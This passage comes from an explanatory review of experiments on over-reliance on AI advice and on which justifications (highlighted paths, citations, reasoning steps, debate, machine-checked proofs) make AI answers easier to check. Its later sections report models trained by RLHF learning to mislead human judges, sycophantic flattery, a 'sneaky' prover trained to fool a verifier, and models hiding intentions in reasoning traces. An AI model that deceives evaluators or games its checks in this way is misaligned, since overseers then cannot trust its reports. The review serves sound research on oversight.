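On mazes of 10 by 10 squares, the highlighting did not change how often people accepted a wrong exit, since they could solve the maze about as easily as they could check the path. There was still no clear difference on 25 by 25 mazes. On 50 by 50 mazes, the highlighting reduced over-reliance, and an exploratory analysis found that it also made people more accurate.

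The format of the justification mattered as much as the maze. Another group received the highlighted path as a list of directions, such as "left, up, right, up", which they had to trace through the maze. These directions did no better than the suggested exit alone. In a small follow-up, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, which made errors more obvious. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong exit.

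People seem to know which explanations save them work. In the last experiment, participants chose between doing mazes for 100 credits with only the AI's suggestion and doing them for fewer credits with an explanation too. They were willing to give up about 17 more credits for highlighting on medium mazes than on small ones, and about 19 more for highlighting than for written directions.

These results may explain some of the failures in earlier experiments. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that Bansal and colleagues' participants could judge a review about as easily as study the highlighting, and that the written arguments on the logic questions were too complicated to save effort. In Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023), Helena Vasconcelos says that few kinds of explanation available to developers take much less work to check than doing the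 task.

The mazes were an ideal case, however, because every wrong answer came with a path through a wall and no right answer did. Anyone who looked carefully could be certain whether an answer was right. GPT-4V's paragraphs about moles were short and easy to read, yet lay people couldn't use them to catch errors. Making justifications easier to check helps only if people can tell right answers from wrong ones by checking them, so some formats are more promising than others.

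### What people gain by checking

Vasconcelos and colleagues also varied the reward. In an experiment with 114 people, each participant earned one cent per correct maze in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other. People accepted fewer wrong exits when the reward was higher, with or without highlighting.

Pay might affect whether people check because it determines how much they gain by catching a mistake. If the AI is wrong one time in five, someone who catches and corrects every mistake gains roughly 10 cents per maze on average at the higher rate. At the lower rate they gain a fifth of a cent, which is hardly worth tracing a path through a large maze for. If the AI were wrong only one time in a hundred, checking would earn half a cent per maze even at the higher rate. So people have less reason to check each answer as models improve, unless the remaining mistakes become more serious.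 Participants who accept everything in a low-paid experiment may be lazy, but they may also have judged correctly that checking earns too little to be worth the effort.

A financial interest in the outcome doesn't always make people want reasons. In a loan experiment by the economist Alex Chan, people whose pay depended on whether borrowers repaid tended to skip the explanations. One possible reason is that the AI's prediction already gave them the information they were paid to care about. In the maze experiment, reading the explanation was an easy way to find out whether the AI was wrong. In lending, an explanation may show which facts about a borrower influenced the prediction without helping the lender tell whether this borrower will repay. Skipping it can then make sense for the lender's income, even if the lender misses something that matters to the applicant.

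### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

Designers can also force people to think. Hospitals use checklists and compulsory pauses to interrupt snap judgements, which psychologists call "cognitive forcing functions". *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) applied the idea to AI advice in an experiment with 199 online participants.

Participants looked at photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrate with one that was similar in flavour but lower in carbohydrate. A simulated AI suggested replacements with figures for carbohydrate and flavour, but it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrate in a quarter of the meals. In the ordinary designs, people saw the suggestion and explanation immediately, and one of these designs also warned them when the AI was unsure. In the three forcing designs, people either decided before seeing the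 advice and could then change their answer, waited 30 seconds for the advice, or had to click a button to see it.

When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people followed it 64% of the time with the ordinary designs and 48% of the time with the forcing designs, which made them stop and think. They found the right ingredient in 8% of these cases with the ordinary designs and 27% with the forcing designs. People with no AI found it 49% of the time on the same meals, so even with the forcing designs, people did much worse than they would have without the advice.

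Forcing people to think did not make them more accurate overall. They chose the right ingredient 57% of the time, compared with 56% for the ordinary designs, so they must have done worse when the AI was right. These averages imply that they accepted about 67% of the AI's right answers, down from 72%. Their discrimination therefore rose from about 8 points to about 19. But the AI was right three times out of four, so the smaller loss on its right answers nearly cancelled the larger gain on its wrong ones.

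All the designs with AI included explanations, so the experiment can't show whether people examined the reasons more closely or just relied on what they could see for themselves. It also found no significant difference between the three forcing designs, in which people decided first, waited for the advice or had to ask for it. People tended to dislike the designs that protected them best. On the full task, which included finding the best replacement, the forcing designs clearly helped only people who said they enjoy effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, their success rate rose from 2% to 11%, while other people's rose from 3% to 6%, a difference that could be due to chance.

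The dermatology experiments also tested whether it matters when people see the AI's advice. Half the participants gave a diagnosis, then saw the advice and gave a final diagnosis. The other half saw the advice first, gave a diagnosis, and then reconsidered it with the advice hidden. Final accuracy was practically the same in both orders, for both lay people and physicians.

Seeing the advice first seemed to make more people deferential. Among lay people, the share rose by an average of 8.4 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Among physicians who read GPT-4V's reasons, it rose by 19 points. But each of the eight combinations of explanation and order had only about 19 physicians, so a 19-point rise is three or four people.

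Descriptions of this finding vary in strength, and the most cautious one fits the data best. It is in the published abstract, on a Stanford University page, which says only that seeing the AI's suggestion first "may lead to stronger anchoring bias". The preprint's abstract states that this order led to worse outcomes when the suggestion was wrong. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead author's department, says that clinicians became "noticeably more likely" to defer.

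There is also a case for giving advice early. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which suggestions from diagnostic software made doctors significantly more accurate when they saw them before forming a hypothesis, but hardly helped afterwards. Whether early advice is better may therefore depend on how often the AI is right when the doctor is wrong.

### Warnings, hints and hidden answers

Even people who have already decided for themselves may need more help to judge an AI's advice. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) tested three changes to advice from GPT-4o with 400 participants. Participants answered two LSAT logic questions and estimated how many beans were in two jars, then saw good or bad advice and answered again. One group saw the ordinary advice. The other groups saw advice with a disclaimer about relying on the model, advice that highlighted words the model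 was unsure of, or guidance that left out the direct answer so that people had to work it out.

The additions made people less likely to follow bad advice, but generally less likely to follow good advice too. They seem to have made people more reluctant to follow advice overall, rather than better at telling good advice from bad. The disclaimer was a partial exception, because it helped people rely on the advice more appropriately for the logic questions, but not for the jars. Highlighting uncertain words had the least effect, perhaps because uncertainty about the next word is different from uncertainty about the conclusion. Leaving out the answer made people better at sticking to their own correct judgements, but they took significantly longer to read the advice.

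In some conditions, people's confidence rose more after they wrongly followed or wrongly rejected the advice than after they chose correctly. Users therefore can't easily tell from how sure they feel whether they have checked enough.

### Fitting the reasons to the user's trust

Giving every user the same warning makes little sense if some already reject too many of the AI's answers. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2025) propose that an AI change what it shows according to how much the user currently trusts it. It would give reasons for its answer when trust is low, and give reasons against its answer or make the user pause when trust is high.

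The participants were lay people answering school science questions and doctors diagnosing patients from lists of symptoms. On each of 30 problems, they gave an answer, saw a simulated AI's answer and confidence, and could then change their own answer. They then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. This outcome feedback let them adjust their trust as they went along.

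When doctors' trust in the AI was high, they accepted 26% of its misdiagnoses, compared with 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise. Trust levels were not assigned at random, so part of these differences could come from the kinds of people who trust AI more.

Adapting the reasons to the user's level of trust reduced inappropriate reliance, meaning both over-reliance and under-reliance, by up to 38% and improved the accuracy of decisions by up to 20%. These are the best results across several settings, and each condition had only 20 doctors or 30 lay people. Pauses reduced over-reliance but not under-reliance, which makes sense because extra time does little to help a person who distrusts the AI. Srinivasan and Thomason found similar benefits when they replaced the simulated AI with a real language model.

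This approach uses persuasion to correct over- and under-reliance on AI. It chooses which reasons to show a user based on her trust, regardless of whether the answer is right, so a very trusting user reads objections to right answers as well as wrong ones. This can still help her, because someone who accepts almost anything after a run of good answers, and almost nothing after a bad one, will accept some wrong answers and reject some right ones even if her ability to judge each answer never changes. Steadying her willingness to accept answers prevents some of these mistakes.

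This would be difficult to put into practice because the participants had to report their trust after every problem. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to estimate trust from people's behavior during the task instead, but none of their methods reliably identified when it was too high or too low.

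## Which kinds of justification are easiest to check?

Two justifications for the same answer can take very different amounts of work to check, as the highlighted path and the written directions did in Vasconcelos and colleagues' maze experiments. For ordinary questions, a model can support its answer with cited documents, written steps, opposing arguments or a formal proof that a computer checks.

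| Kind of justification | What the user has to do | What it shows if it passes |
|---|---|---|
| Cited documents | Open the source and compare it with the claim | This source supports the claim |
| Written steps | Check every step and every fact | The answer follows from those facts |
| Opposing arguments | Decide which side has the better case | The answer survived the objections that this opponent raised |
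| Machine-checked proof | Run the checker and read the formal statement | The formal statement is true |

### Cited documents

Checking a citation mostly takes reading, so people who know little about the subject should be able to do it. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people eight claims from fact-checking websites. A language model had judged each claim true or false, and half of its verdicts were wrong. All participants saw the verdict, the model's certainty and two boxes they could click to read the documents the verdict was based on. One group saw only this, a second also read a justification of the verdict, and a third also read an account of what made the model more or less certain. Participants then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

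One claim was that a windmill could spin until it falls apart without producing as much energy as it took to build. According to a document, this distorts a quotation that originally said a windmill on a good site could repay that energy in three years or less. A reader doesn't need to know engineering to see that the document contradicts the claim.

Participants said they used the documents in 67.8% of their decisions, more than any other information. Among people who saw no written explanation, 83% opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that saw one, so people partly used the explanation in place of the documents. This doesn't seem to have made them worse at telling right verdicts from wrong ones. Across all groups, people accepted 73% of the right verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones, and the gap was between 37 and 39 points in each group.

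Every group had the documents, so the experiment didn't directly measure how much they helped. But the researchers balanced the model's certainty across right and wrong verdicts, so certainty can't account for the gap. In the group without explanations, that leaves the documents and what people already knew. People in that group said they used their own knowledge in only about a quarter of their decisions, so the documents probably account for most of the gap.

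Warren and colleagues also made checking easier than it usually is. They gave participants only two documents, which opened beside the claim, and told them to treat both as reasonably reliable. They left out the names of the sources so that opinions of particular outlets wouldn't affect the results. Some participants tried to guess how good a source was from its style, and took statistics as a sign of quality.

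### How often people open the sources

Outside such experiments, people seldom open the cited sources. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) reports that users clicked a source cited in Google's AI summary on 1% of their visits to pages that had one. They clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without a summary. Pew Research Center (2025) analysed the browsing of 900 American adults and found that 58% had made at least one search in March 2025 that produced an AI summary.

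Chatbot users check references a little more often. In a user study of several chatbots, *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) found that people checked references most with ChatGPT, hovering over about 22% of them and clicking about 12%. Users stayed highly satisfied even with chatbots whose references were less accurate. Participants in Kim and colleagues' study relied less on wrong answers when the reply cited sources, but they clicked a source only 22–28% of the time, so much of that benefit may have come without anyone reading the sources.

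A citation can also raise trust when nobody reads it. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Each answer came with zero, one or five citations. ChatGPT wrote the answer first, and the researchers then searched Google for relevant pages to cite, so the cited pages played no part in producing it. For some participants, the researchers replaced these citations with random links from other people's questions.

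Average trust was 7.73 with no citation, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. After adjusting for age, education and similar factors, relevant citations raised trust by about 0.39 points and random ones by about 0.13. Much of the gap between relevant and random citations probably reflects differences between the people in the two groups. The links appeared only as numbers, and people had to hover over a number to see the web address, which they did for just 9.8% of the answers with citations. When people checked random links, trust in those answers averaged 7.55, but this drop was too small, and affected too few answers, to explain most of the gap.

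Ding and colleagues found that a numbered link by itself slightly increased people's trust. They didn't measure reliance or record which answers were right, so their results can't show whether citations led people to accept more wrong answers.

### How often the source supports the claim

It matters that people don't open citations, because many citations don't support the claims attached to them. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on research questions that required searching the web. With the leading commercial models, at least 94% of the links worked and more than 80% led to a page on the right topic. But the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims that cited them, according to a language model that the researchers had calibrated against human judgement. A user who only checks that a link leads to a relevant page will therefore miss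 most of the failures.

Letting the models search more made their citations less reliable. As the researchers raised the limit on searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of claims supported by their cited sources fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6, even though the links still worked and were still on topic.

These figures depend on strict counting. Onweller and colleagues applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, and they counted a claim as unsupported if the evaluator was unsure. In another benchmark, described in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026), citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's research tool to 94% for Claude with web search. Even at 94%, a report with 50 citations would contain about three inaccurate ones.

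The number of citations is a poor guide to which answers to trust. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro cited sources least often but was third in accuracy, at 93.7%. GPT-5 cited them second most often but was fifth in accuracy, at 85.0%.

A reader who opens only one cited source can miss some errors. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) studies "smoothing", in which a conclusion is stronger than the cited documents as a whole justify. In one example, a report stated that a technique "fundamentally resolves" a problem when the documents showed only that it reduces the problem. A reader who opened one of those documents would see that the technique helps and might not notice the overstatement.

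One AI agent searched the cited documents for support, and another searched them for qualifications and counterexamples. A language model then scored each conclusion from 1 (faithful) to 5. For all seven systems, at least 22% of conclusions scored 3 or more, meaning they were overstated enough to mislead. The rate was about a quarter for GPT Sol 5.6, around half for Claude Opus 5.5, and 85–93% for Gemini Deep Research. The scoring is somewhat subjective. In a sample of 73 conclusions, a human annotator agreed with only 62% of the scores of 3 or more.

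Models overstate their conclusions partly because they, like their users, rarely open the cited pages. GPT Luna 5.6 opened 19% of the pages it cited and Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2%. For the rest, they relied on search results. When Singha Roy and colleagues gave the models the full documents and told them to match their claims to the evidence, the share of overstated conclusions fell from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet.

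Even a source that fully supports a claim may be wrong. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) found that four popular AI search engines cite some AI-generated pages, so the user may be checking one model's statement against another's. Opening a source works best for narrow claims, such as what a law says or what a study measured. To check a claim about what the evidence shows overall, the user would have to look for the documents the model left out.

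### Written steps

A user can check written steps without opening anything else. But she has to follow all of them, because one bad step can make the answer wrong. The layout of the steps might therefore affect how easy they are to check.

*Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) compared six layouts in a study of 50 people. GPT-5 answered arithmetic problems, logic puzzles and questions that combined facts from several passages. The researchers kept only the problems GPT-5 got right in every layout, then planted one error in some of the texts. Participants had to pick the step with the error or say there was none.

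| Layout | False alarms on correct text | Planted errors correctly located | Participants' favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain steps | 7.7% | 95.5% | 22% |
| A series of smaller problems | 20.8% | 90.5% | 22% |
| Steps from the majority of several attempts | 12.5% | 73.2% | 0% |
| Direct answer | 12.5% | 60.0% | 6% |
| A plan, then steps | 19.2% | 57.1% | 26% |
| A general template, then steps | 17.4% | 52.2% | 14% |

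Plain steps produced the fewest false alarms and made errors easiest to locate. The most popular layout, which gave a plan before carrying it out, produced more than twice as many false alarms, and people located little more than half of its errors. A plan may look organised, but it may also give readers more text in which to suspect a mistake.

People were partly right about which layout helped them catch mistakes. When asked which made errors easiest to notice, 16 of the 50 chose plain steps, more than chose any other layout. But the series of smaller problems got the most votes for locating errors (13 to 10) and for evaluating the reasoning critically (16 to 6). People did locate errors well with that layout, but they also raised the most false alarms with it, which could lead them to reject correct answers.

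The experiment is small, and its design makes the exact figures hard to interpret. Each person judged each layout once in this part, so each layout's two percentages together come from at most 50 judgements. The difference between 7.7% and 20.8% false alarms could be as little as three judgements. The difference between locating 95.5% and 57.1% of errors is much less likely to be due to chance. However, each person saw the same problem in all six layouts, some with an error and some without, so they could have spotted a mistake by remembering a correct version. The questions about facts also had planted errors in only two layouts, the smaller problems and the template, so those two layouts were tested with a different mix of errors.

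In *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Schröppel (2026) tried to design reasoning steps that are easy to check. Each step stated its goal, assumptions and result, so that a reader could verify it without remembering the rest. Clicking a step highlighted the earlier steps it depended on. In an experiment with 80 people, 37 saw these steps and 43 saw ordinary ones. Each person judged four answers to math word problems, two of which were wrong.

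People rated the new steps as easier to use than ordinary steps (6.09 against 5.69 on a seven-point scale) and more useful (5.83 against 5.43). But people who saw the new steps judged 62% of the answers correctly, compared with 68% for those who saw ordinary steps, a difference that could be due to chance. The new steps may also have made wrong answers harder to catch, a more worrying possibility that Schröppel doesn't discuss. Only 13 of the 37 people with the new steps caught at least one of the two wrong answers, compared with 24 of the 43 with ordinary steps. That gap is close to the usual threshold for statistical significance.

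The length of the new steps may explain this result. They were about three times as long because each had to repeat information that ordinary steps leave implicit, so the whole argument took longer to check even though each step was easier to check. *Human-AI Chain-of-Thought* (Conklin and North, 2026) mentions other recent studies with a similar pattern, including one in which people liked a display more but performed no better with it. Conklin and North propose a workspace where users could revise a model's earlier assumptions, but they have not yet tested whether it improves decisions.

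Software can also direct the reader to suspicious steps. *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) presents ReasonDiag, a tool for reasoning traces that run to dozens of steps or more. It splits a trace into sentences and works out which earlier sentences each one depends on. It looks up factual claims on the web, and it translates logical steps into formulas for a program that tests whether each conclusion follows. Suppose a trace gives 1992 as the year the Hubble Space Telescope was launched, then subtracts 1992 from 2025. The subtraction is a sensible next step, but the launch was in 1990. The tool marks the factual error in red and draws lines to the later steps that depend on it.

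On 13 traces that people had labelled by hand, ReasonDiag found 80% of the errors, but only 31% of the sentences it flagged were wrong. Asking GPT-5 to judge each sentence found 66% of the errors, and 43% of the sentences it flagged were wrong. Chen and colleagues accept more false alarms because a user can inspect a flagged sentence and dismiss it, but would have to search the whole trace for a missed error. This is reasonable if users can tell real errors from false alarms. Sixteen people who tried the tool rated it 6.25 out of 7 for locating wrong steps, but the researchers didn't compare them with people who read the trace unaided, and participants in Lim's and Schröppel's studies liked formats that didn't help them.

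An arithmetic answer must be right if every step is correct, but a diagnosis may still be wrong because the steps left something out. The reader of a very long argument probably hasn't checked every step, which is how she can miss the flaw in an obfuscated one.

### Opposing arguments

A reader who can't find the flaw in an argument may recognise it when someone else points it out. AI debate relies on this by giving each side a reason to show the judge the flaws in the other's argument.

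In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), two language models read a long story and argued for different answers to a question about it, one right and one wrong. The human judges couldn't read the story, but the debaters could quote from it, and the software marked each quotation that matched the text. The judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they had neither the story nor a debate. Debate also worked better than "consultancy", in which a single model argues for an answer that may be wrong. A judge in consultancy is in a similar position to someone reading a one-sided justification.

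This case favoured debate because the debaters knew something the judge didn't, and a single quotation could often settle the question. In *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton, Siegel and colleagues tested debate on more kinds of question, including mathematics, programming and logic, with weaker language models as judges. Debate again beat consultancy when the consultant had to argue for an answer chosen at random. Compared with letting the judge answer alone, debate helped on reading questions where only the debaters had the text, but results were mixed on the other tasks. Hearing two arguments may not be enough to help a judge who can see the whole problem and still can't solve it.

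Later work used questions on which judges already had strong opinions. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) had people judge factual claims about COVID-19. People were more accurate after a debate than after hearing from a single AI adviser. Those who already held mainstream views gained more than sceptics did, so debate did not remove the effect of prior beliefs. The prover-estimator experiments of 2026 raise a different problem. The trained models settled into degenerate strategies, and a judge can't benefit from an opponent that has stopped looking for errors.

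A two-sided justification is a weaker form of debate. One model writes both sides, neither side answers the other, and the user still sees which answer the AI recommends. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, when DeepSeek V3 objected to mistakes that an answer didn't contain, there was no opposing debater who could point this out.

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), Tim Miller proposes replacing recommendations with "evaluative AI", which shows evidence for and against each option and leaves the choice to the user. A doctor considering three diagnoses would see which findings support and count against each of them, including the one she already favours. Without a recommendation to accept, she couldn't over-rely on one in the usual sense, but a biased selection of evidence could still mislead her.

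With Miller's proposal, the user has to do more work than with any ordinary justification, because she weighs all the evidence herself. She also doesn't see the AI's preferred answer. If the AI is right 95% of the time, that answer is strong evidence, and hiding it could lead her to make more mistakes overall. The proposal makes most sense when the user is an expert and the AI is no more accurate than she is. It also depends on the AI finding the relevant evidence. Radiologists who saw GPT-4's list of five diagnoses usually followed its first choice even when it was wrong, so showing several options is not enough to make people consider them all. However, that list gave only a short reason for each diagnosis and ranked them, which Miller's design would avoid.

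If an answer wins a debate, the judge learns that this opponent failed to defeat it. The win is stronger evidence that the answer is correct if the opponent is good at finding errors and the judge would recognise them.

### Proofs that a computer checks

For some mathematical questions, a program can check a proof for errors so the user doesn't have to. One such proof checker, Lean, tests proofs against fixed rules of logic. Someone first writes the claim in Lean's formal language, then supplies a proof. The proof may use shortcuts that fill in routine parts, but Lean expands these into elementary steps. A small core program, the kernel, then checks every step and rejects the proof if any step breaks a rule.

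Lean will accept a proof that 36 + 59 = 95, because it can calculate the sum from the definition of addition, and it will reject any attempted proof that the answer is 85. Lean's kernel applies the same rules whether the proof came from a mathematician, a student or a language model, and fluent writing doesn't affect the result. Length is also much less of a problem, because the kernel checks every step instead of a sample.

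In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. According to OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026), the models found the proof on October 18, and a Lean version followed the next day. OpenAI published both on October 26. Specialists could take months to check an ordinary proof of such a result, but anyone with the right software can confirm that the Lean version has no gaps, even without understanding it.

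The user still has to make sure that Lean has checked the right claim. Suppose a bank wants proof that its software never lets a customer withdraw more than the account holds. A programmer states this as "the balance minus the withdrawal is never less than zero" and represents both amounts as natural numbers, which are whole numbers from zero up. In Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives zero, so the statement is true of every withdrawal, including $500 from an account with $100 in it. Lean would accept the proof even if the software let customers overdraw their accounts.

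A statement can also go wrong by assuming too much. If its assumptions contradict each other, anything follows from them, so even a valid proof is worthless. Lean also lets people write "sorry" in place of a missing proof, though it gives a warning, and add assumptions of their own. A user can find both by asking Lean to list every assumption a theorem depends on.

Reading the statement is usually far less work than reading the proof, but the reader must know both the subject and the formal language. For a famous conjecture, many mathematicians can compare the formal version with the one they know. They can also test the definitions by proving simple facts with them. In the bank's case, trying to prove that withdrawing $500 from a $100 balance leaves a debt would have revealed the mistake. The risk is greater when a user describes a new problem in ordinary language and the model writes both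 the formal statement and the proof. The kernel checks only the proof, so the user relies on the model for the translation. ReasonDiag has the same weakness when it turns sentences into formulas.

Most questions people ask a chatbot have no formal statement. Lean can't determine whether Dave should have chemotherapy, because the answer depends on medical evidence and what he values. It could check a calculation within the argument, but someone would still have to judge the facts used in that calculation.

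A machine-checked proof is also purely a justification. It doesn't record the approaches that the model tried and abandoned, or what led it to the one that worked. If the model adds a story about how it had the idea, the kernel can't test it. The proof may not help people understand the mathematics much either. Someone who sees Lean accept the proof of the local smoothing conjecture knows that the conjecture is true but may have no idea why, much as a student could read one of MYCIN's rules without learning what made it hold. Mathematicians usually want to know which idea made a proof work so that they can use it on other problems. For that they still need a version written for people, though they can read it already knowing that the conjecture is true.

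## How do training and developers' rules shape the justifications models give?

How much a reader can learn from a sound-looking justification depends partly on how developers trained the model. Many developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's replies or choose between pairs of them, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict these judgments. Developers then train the language model to produce replies that the reward model scores highly.

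Developers want right answers, but raters can only reward answers that look right to them. Raters are often short of time, miss subtle errors, and tend to approve of replies that are assertive, long or flattering. So a model that can't find the right answer may still earn approval by defending a wrong one more persuasively.

### Training on approval

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this happens without anyone intending it. They trained two small models (7 billion parameters each). One read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. The other wrote short programs. People then judged whether the output was correct, without knowing whether it came from before or after the training. Thirty-five people judged the arguments, and they could read the passage and had three minutes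 per question. Ten students judged the programs, and they had ten minutes and could run the code.

| Task and source of the reward | Judges' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Passages, rewarded by a model of how people judged similar arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Passages, rewarded by a model of people's general chatbot preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
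| Programs, rewarded for passing two easy tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' own accuracy hardly changed. In the first row, the judges ended up doing worse than if they had tossed a coin.

Overall approval rose by 6.0, 9.4 and 14.3 percentage points in the three rows. If the share of right outputs stayed constant, these figures imply that out of every 100 outputs, judges approved about 11, 8 and 14 more wrong ones. The number of right ones they approved fell by about 5 in the first row and barely changed in the others. So training made judges more likely to approve outputs and worse at telling right ones from wrong ones.

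The judges put at least as much effort into checking the model's work after training as before. They used the full three minutes on the passages both times, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them. But the text they were checking had changed. Before training, an argument for a wrong answer might begin by defending option A and end by defending option B. Afterwards, the arguments were more consistent and their invented evidence was more convincing. Sunnie Kim and colleagues found that people relied less on wrong answers when an explanation contradicted itself, so the training removed one of the few flaws that ordinary readers are known to notice. Similarly, the trained model's programs had fewer of the common errors that judges looked for first, and they were harder to read, so judges had to depend on their own tests. One of these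 programs passed every test its judge wrote but only 27% of the benchmark's tests.

The experiment is less like ordinary RLHF than the paper's title suggests. The researchers based the reward for programs on two easy tests, because judges in a pilot had written only two or three simple tests each. This reward agreed with people's verdicts nearly as well as people agreed with each other (a correlation of 0.59, against 0.63), but it was still a stand-in for human approval. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or fragments of text, and the model that read them, Llama 2, normally handles only 4,096 at once, so it may often have lacked the evidence it needed. If so, arguing better was the easiest way to get more reward. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness directly, accuracy improved and the models' wrong answers misled judges far less often, which is good evidence that the flawed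 rewards caused the problem.

Later events support the general worry more than the exact figures. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model excessively flattering. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company blamed the problem partly on a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Flattery differs from a convincing false argument, but both can earn approval without improving an answer.

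For mathematics and programming, developers now often reward answers that software can check. These rewards don't depend on how convincing or clear the model's writing is. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1 that DeepSeek trained largely in this way, produced reasoning traces that were hard to read and mixed several languages. Adding a reward for keeping to one language made R1's traces more readable but its performance slightly worse.

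### A helpful prover, a sneaky prover and a small verifier

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues had earlier found the same problem at OpenAI, using school arithmetic questions (*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, 2024). When they rewarded a model only for correct final answers, it began solving each question in several ways, and its solutions eventually became largely unintelligible. Contractors who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate.

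To fix this, they rewarded solutions that a much weaker model could check. A large language model, the prover, writes solutions, and a small one, the verifier, scores how likely each is to be correct. A prompt tells the prover to be either "helpful", writing correct solutions that convince the verifier, or "sneaky", writing incorrect solutions that convince it. The researchers know the answers to all the problems, so they can tell whether each solution is correct or incorrect and whether that matches the prover's role.

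For each problem, the prover makes several attempts. Let V be the amount by which the verifier's score for one attempt exceeds the average for all of them. If V is positive, the reward is:

| | Solution is right | Solution is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful role | +V | −V |
| Sneaky role | −V | +V |

An attempt that is no more convincing than average receives a reward of −1 in either role. Approval training gives a convincing wrong answer a high reward, but here the helpful prover's penalty for a wrong solution increases with how convincing the solution is.

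Training runs in rounds. The researchers first train a verifier on equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, then train the prover against it until the sneaky solutions fool the verifier. The next round's verifier learns from those solutions too. Over the rounds, the sneaky prover needed more and more training to find wrong solutions that fooled the verifier.

Two conditions define success. Completeness means that the helpful prover always writes correct solutions and the verifier accepts them. Soundness means that the verifier rejects every wrong solution that a prover of the same kind can write. Kirchner and colleagues prove that an idealised version of the game has an equilibrium exactly when both conditions can hold, but the proof doesn't guarantee that real networks will reach it.

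The training helped people judge the helpful prover's solutions. Contractors became faster and more accurate as the rounds went on. By the end, they judged these solutions about as well as the original model's, which imitated human-written mathematics. By then the prover was getting substantially more problems right, though still fewer than the model trained only for correctness. The researchers call this loss a "legibility tax".

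Contractors' accuracy can rise because more of the solutions are right, so it doesn't measure only how well they spot errors. More correct solutions can't fully explain the rise, though, since the model trained only for correctness was right most often and its solutions were harder to judge. The larger doubt is whether the results apply more widely, because the study used one set of fairly easy, standardised problems. The method also needs questions with known answers, so models can't be trained this way directly on many of the questions people most want help with.

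Training a model to deceive may also make its errors harder to spot. GPT-4's ratings suggest that the sneaky prover's later solutions were mostly sound, with the error confined to a small part. Contractors also seemed to get worse at spotting these errors, though the researchers warn that this result comes from a pilot study with design flaws.

The method's success depended on the verifier's size. It worked when the verifier's initial training had used between about a thousandth and a sixtieth as much computing power as the prover's. When the verifier had used a ten-thousandth as much, training became unstable and the provers were weak. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the prover solved problems well, but people found its solutions hard to follow. The researchers suspect that a prover can easily predict the mistakes of a verifier so similar to itself.

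They also tried dropping the roles and rewarding the prover only for convincing the verifier, which is closer to ordinary RLHF. Retraining the verifier each round made it somewhat harder to fool. However, in another flawed pilot, people did not get significantly better at judging the solutions. The benefit to human readers may therefore depend on rewarding both the truth and the persuasiveness of the answer.

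Legibility, as Kirchner and colleagues use the term, is a property of justifications, and they contrast it with explaining the model's reasoning. They suggest separating the two, so that one model reasons freely and a second turns the result into something a person can check. This might avoid the legibility tax. It would also avoid putting pressure on the reasoning trace, which they worry could lead a model to hide its intentions. But the text the user reads would then play no part in producing the answer.

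### Models that prove their own answers

A neural network verifier can be fooled. In *Models that prove their own correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) instead used a fixed program that never accepts a wrong answer. They trained a model to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers (the largest number that divides both) and to prove each answer to the program.

Suppose the model is asked for the greatest common divisor of 60 and 84. It answers 12 and supplies two more numbers, 3 and −2. The program checks that 12 divides both 60 and 84, then that 3 × 60 − 2 × 84 = 12. Any number that divides both 60 and 84 also divides 3 × 60 − 2 × 84, which is 12, so it can't be larger than 12. If the model had answered 6, no pair of whole numbers would have passed, because every such combination of 60 and 84 is a multiple of 12.

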